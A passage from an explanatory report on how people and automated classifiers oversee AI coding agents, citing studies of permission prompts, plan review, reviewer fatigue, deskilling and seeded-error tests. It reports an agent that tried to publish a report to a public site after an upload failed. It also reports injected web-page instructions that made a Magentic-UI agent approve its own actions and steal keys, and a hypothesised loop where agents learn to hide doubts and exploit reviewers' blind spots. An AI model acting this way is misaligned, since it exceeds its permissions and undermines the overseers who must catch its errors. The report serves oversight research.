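The classifier can also give different verdicts on the same action. Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 bad actions to Claude Code's check three times under the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. An agent that retries a command may therefore get a different verdict, which is another reason to limit the number of attempts.

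Nobody has compared people with the classifier on these 24 actions. A developer who knows which files are theirs might do better, at least if the prompt names the owner. But stating the limit once in the request takes less effort than checking every prompt for violations.

### How people approve in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier count. This doesn't prove that they aren't reading the prompts, because if only one command in 10,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and makes no mistakes should still approve at least 97%. The evidence of inattention comes from the planted commands.

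Developers also admit to approving actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Checking the finished code can't replace checking the actions, because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the code.

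Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. They may be more careful people, or the habit may give them something concrete to check.

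Experienced users shift from approving actions to monitoring them, but their reasons for interrupting make this look less reassuring as a safety measure. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the main reasons listed. These interruptions mostly help the agent complete its task, and they depend on the user noticing a problem while the agent is running.

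Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

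These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose that one session in 1,000 involves serious harm in both modes, and that the systems flag all of these. If they flag 16 manual sessions in every 1,000 but 42 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions come out at 6.3% and 2.4%, exactly as Anthropic found, although neither mode is safer. (The counts are invented.)

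Users also chose their own mode. Developers working on live systems, where an agent can do more serious harm, may have kept manual approval for that reason. The rating may also count an action as unrequested even if the user read the prompt and knowingly approved it. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment with the testers is much better evidence.

### Asking about the plan instead

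Claude Code can also write a plan and wait for approval before it changes any files. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual actions.

The gap suggests that people engage more when an agent asks for approval less often and each request covers more. A plan describes what the agent intends to do and why, so a developer can compare it with what they wanted, while most permission prompts show a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that, across the industry, plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, while prompts for single commands, which are far more common, give them the least.

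Plans also address the problems that most often make developers step in. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Rejecting a plan rules out the approach before the agent starts work on it.

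But the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show how many dangerous steps users would notice, because nobody planted any in the plans. Many of the rejections are probably requests for changes, since the rejection option is labelled "No, keep planning". People who ask for a plan may also be more interested in reading it. And the two percentages count different things, since a session can have one plan and dozens of prompts. At a 3% rejection rate, 13 prompts produce as many refusals on average as one plan.

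A plan also can't list the actions that an agent improvises when something goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Someone who approved the plan would have seen only that the agent meant to upload a report.

Plan approval and automated checks therefore work well together. The person decides on the direction and states the limits, and the classifier checks each action, including those nobody foresaw. Claude Code's plan prompt offers this combination as its first option, but the user still has to supply the limits. A one-sentence list of the files, accounts or systems the agent may touch would address the weakness Yang and colleagues found.

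Some actions still need human review. Anthropic advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Developers seem to want a similar exception, since 65% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

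A team can require approval for a few chosen commands by writing an "ask" rule, which triggers a prompt even in auto mode. The rule has to match the way the agent writes the command. A rule for "git push", which sends code to a shared project, misses the command if the agent puts an option between the two words. A short program that inspects the whole command is more reliable.

Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make this review work. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could have had much effect. A developer approving a change to a live database needs to see which records it will alter and whether anyone can restore them, and needs enough time to check.

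## Designing a review that a person can carry out

A developer approving a change to a live database, much like any other reviewer of an agent's work, needs to know the goal, the exact change the agent proposes, and its consequences. They also need evidence independent of the agent's account, enough time to examine it, and the power to refuse. A request can look complete even when one of these is missing.

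### What goes missing

People often leave part of the goal out of their instructions. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an agent worked out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The aquarium charges Washington residents different prices, but the task didn't say where the family lived. The agent assumed they lived outside the state, and only two of the 12 people overseeing it noticed the assumption.

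*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Its developers found that agents often did more in a step than the step's description said, so a person who approves the description may not know the full change. The consequences can be just as unclear, since a click on "Continue" might open another page or place an order.

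One participant in the aquarium study also added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the agent's log, three items had gone into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Checking the cart would have been more reliable than reading the log.

A reviewer doesn't have enough time to check a 40-page plan that arrives five minutes before a deadline. Reviewers may also lack the power to refuse, even when the screen has a "reject" button, if their bonus depends on output and so gives them a reason not to press it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving work, and that employers drop targets that discourage careful checking.

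The agent must also have no access to the approval button. When Mozannar and colleagues disabled Magentic-UI's protections and put malicious instructions on a web page, they got the agent to log into its own control page and approve its own actions.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people oversaw three tasks at once using Magentic-UI's standard display, which lists the plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten, and the aquarium prices in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them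 got the right answer.

Eight of the same people took part in the second study, which compared three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a specification listing the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people identified it as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification.

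The specification also took the longest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer, compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked summary. Each display had its own tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of these differences. People's explanations are more informative than the differences. People often said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

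The third study was a controlled comparison with 12 new people. Each judged four answers with the standard record and four with an improved version, which added a specification linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Half the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes to judge each one.

| | Standard record | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
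| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence in wrong answers they accepted, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report overall accuracy of 73% and 77% for the two displays, and the counts in the first two rows were calculated from their averages. The catch rate was 54% with either display, so the small gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The faster error-finding could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

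Green check marks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers wrote the specification by hand but followed the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a check mark. The display made the agent's account clearer but gave reviewers no second source. Reviewers could also use a browser, and many redid the task, which may have obscured differences between the displays. A checklist would probably work better if something other than the agent judged whether each requirement was met.

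### Editing the plan or taking over midway

Someone who reviews only finished work can't prevent mistakes made along the way. Magentic-UI therefore shows the user a plan in plain language, which they can edit before accepting, and lets them take over the browser at any time. It also asks for approval before actions that its developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file. When an action may or may not be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether approval is needed.

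Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and running code. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. It answered 51.9% correctly when it could get help from a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, although it requested help in only 10% of tasks.

The simulated user was another language model, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for most of the improvement. It also couldn't get bored or distracted. The experiment shows that an agent does better with good information, but provides little evidence about whether a person would notice its mistakes. In a separate study with 12 real users, several wanted to be able to suggest changes to an action as well as approve or reject it.

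Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a document editor for researchers in which a person and an agent share a plan. The person can assign each step to themselves or the agent, and can correct a step's output before the next step uses it. Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window for about 25 minutes each. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat window, but no easier to use and no more useful. They edited 28 of the 86 steps.

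They also spent less time inspecting output, 34% of the session compared with 54% in the chat window. Correcting each step may have left less to check, or people may have checked less carefully. Feng and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people caught, so either explanation is possible.

CowPilot, a browser extension, puts the person on the loop by showing each proposed action for up to five seconds and then carrying it out unless the person objects. In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) tested the extension on 27 web tasks. The agent alone succeeded in 48%, people alone in 89%, and the two together in 95%. People took an average of 1.1 steps per task with the agent and 9.9 without it.

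Those people were three of the researchers, who presumably knew where the agent was likely to fail. They also had to watch every step because they had only five seconds to stop it, so the agent reduced the attention they needed by less than it reduced the steps they took. With a much weaker model, people and agent together succeeded in 81% of tasks, fewer than people managed alone.

Involving people early seems to help agents finish their work, but none of the three experiments measured how many dangerous actions people stopped, so these success rates can't be read as catch rates.

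### How overseeing can wear down the overseer

All these designs depend on a reviewer who understands the work. Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that people gradually lose that understanding when they oversee agents.

The argument goes back to Bainbridge (1983), who wrote about the operators of automated industrial plants. Automation does the routine work and leaves people to deal with its failures. To take over, operators need the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots. But skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and the irony is that operators get less practice at handling failures as the system becomes more reliable.

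Overseers can also lose track of what the system is doing, even if they keep their skills. A skilled programmer who has spent the afternoon approving an agent's code, rather than writing it, has to work out why each part is there when something breaks. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

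Careless approvals can then make later agents harder to oversee. Suppose a company uses approvals as the reward in training, and its tired reviewers approve 95% of reports that sound certain but only 75% of those that mention a doubt (the figures are invented). If the agent writes equal numbers of each, the average reward is 0.85, and reports that sound certain earn 0.10 more than that while those that mention a doubt earn 0.10 less. Training therefore makes the agent mention doubts less often, even when the work is equally good. The next reviewers see fewer warnings and have less reason to look closely.

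Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent could learn which failures its reviewers tend to miss. They present this as a potential feedback loop and have not trained an agent to demonstrate it. It depends on developers using approvals as a training signal, and those who do could limit the damage by having someone independently recheck a sample of approvals before training on them.

### A measured case: colonoscopy

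Some of the most direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

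The study compared two periods and was not an experiment, and the patients differed between the periods. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but others may have affected the result. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such skill loss only in this study.

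A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill among 13 doctors after AI was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figure was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's change from before AI to after its removal was statistically significant.

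The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. But their trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, because the margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

### Friction, rotation and practice without AI

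Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, some better supported by evidence than others. One is deliberate friction, which makes a person think before approving. For example, reviewers might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Researchers have tested such friction on AI-assisted decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

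In the closest test with agents, Hossain and colleagues compared approval displays and found that people took longer with the best display but caught more forbidden requests. That display gave people more information to read, so the result doesn't suggest that a ten-second delay on an uninformative prompt would help much.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotation, enforced breaks and shared shifts, drawing on research about fatigue and automation. They report no trial in which rotation improved people's oversight of AI agents. Breaks are still worth trying because they are easy to introduce.

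The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that regular practice without AI is enough to prevent skill loss. After the AI was introduced, the examination date determined whether a doctor used it, so doctors still did some examinations without it. If AI did cause the drop, that amount of practice wasn't enough to prevent it. Practice may still help an agent's overseers, particularly if they would otherwise do none of the work themselves.

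Two of the proposals are new and untested. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

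### The case for automated checks instead

A simpler response to tired, deskilled reviewers is to stop relying on their attention and build better automated checks. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports this, because its classifier caught far more of the commands than the paid testers did, regardless of session length.

Mozannar and colleagues' security tests offer some further support, since none of their 24 attack scenarios worked with Magentic-UI's default protections on. With the protections off, malicious web pages got the agent to steal private keys and search email for login codes. The protections included both human approvals and an isolated environment, so we can't tell from these tests how much each contributed. But the isolation kept secrets out of the agent's reach even if a user approved the wrong action.

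Mitchell and colleagues reply that better tools are necessary but not enough. Explanations can increase misplaced trust, as the third Microsoft study suggests, and no interface can fix a reviewer's incentives. But they also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgment, so the disagreement is about how much that leaves for people to do.

Anthropic's result covers commands that look dangerous in themselves, not mistaken goals or unstated limits. The evidence for Mitchell and colleagues' position makes it plausible that overseers lose skill, but much of it comes from other kinds of work. A direct test would follow the same overseers for months and measure whether they caught fewer planted errors over time.

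For now, it makes sense to automate the frequent checks and keep people for the few decisions that depend on what they know. This makes Bainbridge's problem worse in one respect, because someone who reviews two requests a month gets little practice. That reviewer should regularly do some of the underlying work, even if an agent could do it faster.

### Writing the request

The approval software should assemble as much of a review request as possible, because anything the agent writes is part of its own account. A good request takes seven steps:

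1. Quote the goal from the person's original instruction.
2. State the exact change, with the number of items and where they are.
3. Say who or what the change will affect, and whether anyone can undo it.
4. Include at least one piece of evidence that the agent didn't produce, and show any result that counts against the change.
5. List the agent's assumptions and anything it couldn't find.
6. Offer choices besides yes and no, and say what happens if nobody answers.
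7. Give a realistic reading time. If the reviewer doesn't have that long, postpone the action or split the request.

Suppose an agent has been tidying a company's customer database and sends this request: "I found some duplicate customers and checked them carefully. Removing them is safe. Approve?" The reviewer can't tell how many records will disappear, how the agent identified them or what happens if it is wrong. A better version might look like this:

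| Part | Request |
|---|---|
| Goal | The sales manager wrote on Monday: "Remove duplicate customers so that nobody gets two invoices." |
| Change | Merge 1,240 pairs of records in the live customer database, keeping one record from each pair |
| Consequences | Tonight's invoices go out at 6 p.m. using the merged records. The team can restore the old records for 30 days but can't recall an invoice. |
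| Independent evidence | A database query shows that the name and date of birth match in all 1,240 pairs, but the addresses differ in 37. The approval software has attached those 37 pairs and ten others chosen at random. |
| Agent's assumption | Two records with the same name and date of birth belong to the same person |
| Choices | Merge all the pairs; merge only the 1,203 with matching addresses; refuse; ask a question. If nobody answers, the database stays as it is. |
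| Time | About 15 minutes, before 5 p.m. |

The reviewer can now see that the 37 pairs with different addresses are the risky ones. Some of those customers may have moved, but others may be different people who share a name and birthday. The reviewer can approve the other 1,203 pairs before the invoices go out and ask someone in sales to look into the 37.

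## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A clear request gives a reviewer a fair chance of noticing the 37 doubtful pairs of customer records. Finding out whether reviewers notice such problems requires giving them cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. Researchers have done this with thousands of people checking an AI's work.

### Checking figures and correcting grades

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people in the United States check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in companies' emissions reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person saw ten tables and either accepted each figure or marked it as wrong. The researchers scored the answers for the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

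People judged 66% to 68% of these figures correctly, not much better than the 57% they would have scored by marking every figure as wrong. They caught 82% of slips such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count, even though every screen listed those rules. They also rejected correct figures that they didn't understand. One was right only under a technical rule about purchased electricity, and 79% of people marked it as wrong.

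Beck and colleagues also varied three conditions at random. Some people had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was no lower. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag errors and another fix them, which still makes sense where a miss does more damage than a false alarm. It made no meaningful difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, or whether people were offered a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, though the bonus may have been too small to matter.

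A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they raised more false alarms. This is a correlation, so making people more sceptical might not have the same effect. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many misses came from trusting the AI and how many from the difficulty of the tables.

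*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of trusting an AI by changing only the stated source of a suggested grade. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and others that an AI had. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so teachers could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other.

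A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair grade. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points away on average if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points away if it was labelled as an AI's, a difference of 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. When the suggestion was too generous, the gap was about 1.9 points under either label.

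The 22% is how much larger the remaining error was, not how many more teachers missed it. The suggested grade mattered more than the label, since almost half of the three-point error remained even when a colleague had suggested the harsh grade. Teachers left part of the error in place even though the task needed only simple arithmetic. However, each teacher graded just one exercise and had nothing at stake.

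It is less clear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to a harsh AI because they thought it competent, but on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, and they gave these ratings after choosing a grade. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Together with the attitude survey, this pattern is a reason not to choose reviewers for their enthusiasm about AI.

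### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Neither experiment gave people much chance to investigate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their own view, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then searched online. They knew the AI was usually but not always right, and it was in fact right on 75% of the questions.

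People were more confident in the AI's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Confidence rose less when the AI was wrong, so the research did help people somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. But their final accuracy was 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer. The half of the participants who also received questions to investigate, written by the AI, scored 73%.

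Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who finds that three of the AI's four claims are true may become surer of its conclusion, even though the fourth is the one that matters. Alternatively, online sources may be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to investigate the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

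A separate group of ten people worked without the AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show much, particularly without random assignment.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the previous section's suggestion that reviewers record a view before seeing the AI's answer. Every participant did this, but they still became surer of wrong views. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 192 people, gave more encouraging results for showing the case against an answer. People who read AI-written arguments for both options before questioning a model did better when the model's original answer was wrong, but not reliably better overall.

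### Trusting an AI too little

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people's main mistake was overruling the AI when they should have followed it. In the experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. An AI gave the probability that each statement was true, and people could also search the web. The probabilities were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements that the AI rated 80% likely to be true were true.

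People who saw the AI's score were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have achieved alone. They did better than the AI when it gave a 50% chance, getting 62% right, but worse when it gave less than 33% or more than 69%. For example, in a second experiment with new participants, people who saw a score of 81% were right 78% of the time.

They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its score was 50%. They relied on the AI enough to check less, but not enough to accept its answer. The main cause was overconfidence in what they had found themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's score its proper weight would add only 0.1.

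In one experiment, radiologists made a different mistake, judging their own evidence sensibly but giving an AI's predictions too little weight. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with one of the researchers, reports that the AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the roughly 225 radiologists, but that seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. When the AI was uncertain, they did worse with it than without it.

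Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, add that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a doctor sees a shadow and thinks pneumonia is 70% likely, and the AI gives 70% because of the same shadow. If pneumonia were equally likely to be present or absent beforehand, two independent signals would give odds of (7/3)², which is a probability of 84%. But both estimates rest on the same shadow, so the right answer is still about 70%.

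The same person can therefore trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. People tend to accept answers they can't judge and overrule answers when they think they know better. General advice to be more sceptical would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but could also lead them to reject more right ones.

### When leaving the person out raises accuracy

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability a. A reviewer overturns a share d of its wrong answers (the catch rate) and a share f of its right ones (the false alarm rate). Together they are right with probability

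a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d

This is higher than a only if

d / f > a / (1 − a)

When an AI is right 75% of the time, a reviewer improves the results only if their catch rate is more than three times their false alarm rate. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 99 times the false alarm rate. A reviewer whose catch rate stays at 60% and false alarm rate at 2% improves the results until the AI is right about 97% of the time, and makes them worse if the AI gets more accurate than that.

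In the second fact-checking experiment, people who judged every statement with the AI's score were right 72.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases it scored below 33% or above 69% and people decided the rest with its score visible. When people judged those remaining cases without seeing the score, accuracy was 74.7%, so they did nearly as well without the AI's help. Both arrangements were more accurate than the AI alone, which shows that people improved the decisions where the AI was unsure.

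Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026. With web access, the model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw its score for each statement and made every judgement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division of labour between people and the model would raise accuracy only to 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of the cases. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's scores as they did to the old model's in 2024.

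Accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, which is reasonable for fact-checking but not for approving an agent's actions. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes and a miss loses a customer database, a reviewer who lowers accuracy may still be worth having, and the cost formula for reviews is a better guide. Using the AI's confidence to divide work between it and human reviewers also requires a score calibrated on similar cases with known answers, not just the agent's own statement that it is "95% sure".

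### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Anthropic's testers caught a much smaller share of dangerous commands than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did of bad requests. The testers faced one dangerous command per session, whereas half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were bad. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so rarity can't explain the whole gap. But psychologists have found that people searching images also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect.

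Boredom is part of the explanation. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that "our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error", and that people stop paying attention if they check something every day and never find a fault. This is an expert's opinion, but it fits the way Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

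Even a reviewer who never gets bored will miss more errors when they are rare. Suppose that each case gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. For sound cases the impressions vary around 0, for faulty ones they vary around 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer stops every case above some threshold. If a share p of cases is faulty, the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes is

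threshold = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / p)

It rises as errors become rarer, because a mildly suspicious case is then more likely to be a false alarm:

| Share of cases that are faulty | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 84% | 16% |
| One in ten | 46% | 1.8% |
| One in 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

This reviewer tells faulty cases from sound ones equally well in all three rows but becomes less willing to stop a case. When one case in 100 is faulty, the catch rate would return to 84% if the reviewer treated a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer would then also stop about 16 sound cases for every 100 reviewed, so the organization has to be willing to accept these false alarms.

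A reviewer's ability to tell the cases apart, separate from willingness to stop them, is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. All three rows give a d′ of 2. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, d′ was about 1.3 with the conventional prompt and 1.8 with the best display, which suggests that the display helped people recognize bad requests and didn't merely make them more suspicious. If a reviewer's catch rate falls but d′ stays the same, clearer instructions about the cost of a miss may help. If d′ falls too, the reviewer probably needs a break, more information or different work.

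### Planting errors among real cases

None of these experiments can tell a company how well its own reviewers do, but it can find out with seeded errors, known errors planted among real cases. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends planting errors from time to time, tracking which ones reviewers catch and sharing the results with the whole team anonymously. A careful version has the following steps:

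1. Collect errors that have really happened, from incident reports, customer complaints and faults found in earlier versions of the agent. Include slips, correct-looking changes to the wrong item, and violations of a rule.
2. Ask someone who knows the work to confirm that each one is an error and that the reviewer's screen contains enough information to recognize it.
3. Run the errors through the usual automated checks, and keep only those that pass. A reviewer would never see the others.
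4. Put them into the normal queue at random times and in the normal format. Make sure that approving one has no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment.
5. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not when or what kind. Their supervisors shouldn't know either, since they might give something away.
6. Record the decision, the time it took, the reviewer's confidence and the reason for any refusal. Someone who refuses a request because of a spelling mistake hasn't caught the planted deletion.
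7. Have an expert recheck a random sample of ordinary requests, including approved ones, to measure false alarms.
8. Compare catch rates by type of error and by time on task, and run the same errors past any automated check that could replace the reviewer.

The case of the freelancers who did their own research shows why it is useful to ask reviewers how confident they are. A reviewer who is confident in a wrong answer won't ask for help, though an unsure one might.

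Suppose that ten people review an agent's changes to a customer database, and each handles about 1,000 requests a week. The company plants one error per person per week for 12 weeks, 120 in all. Half appear in the first hour of a shift and half after three hours. During the same period, the reviewers also find 25 real errors. (The figures are invented.)

| Type of error | Caught in first hour | Caught after three hours | Overall catch rate | Real errors found | Estimated real errors |
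|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip, such as a wrong number | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 87.5% | 7 | 8 |
| Right change, wrong customers | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 62.5% | 5 | 8 |
| Change that breaks a company rule | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 32.5% | 13 | 40 |
| Total | 40 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 61% | 25 | 56 |

The last column estimates how many real errors of each type there were by dividing the number found by the catch rate for that type. If reviewers catch 32.5% of planted rule violations and have found 13 real ones, there were probably about 40. Across all types, reviewers seem to have missed 31 of 56 real errors, a catch rate of 45%. The overall figure of 61% overstates how well they catch real errors because the company planted equal numbers of each type, while most real errors were of the type that is hardest to catch.

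The table also shows where to act first. A rule whose violations reviewers miss two-thirds of the time would be a good candidate for an automated check, if software can test it. Longer breaks might help reviewers catch changes to the wrong customers, but they would do little for rule violations, which reviewers missed at almost the same rate in the first hour.

### How many planted errors are enough

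A catch rate from a test is only an estimate. With n planted errors and an observed catch rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the margin is 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate for similar people under the same conditions is probably between 11.5% and 15.7%. Few companies can plant 1,053 errors. If reviewers catch 75%, smaller tests leave a much wider range (these figures use Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples):

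| Planted errors | Caught | Likely range of the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% |
| 100 | 75 | 66% to 82% |
| 400 | 300 | 71% to 79% |

A perfect score also proves less than it seems to. If reviewers catch all 20 planted errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/20, so they could still be missing about 15% of errors. (The exact calculation solves (1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05 for the miss rate m, and gives 14%.)

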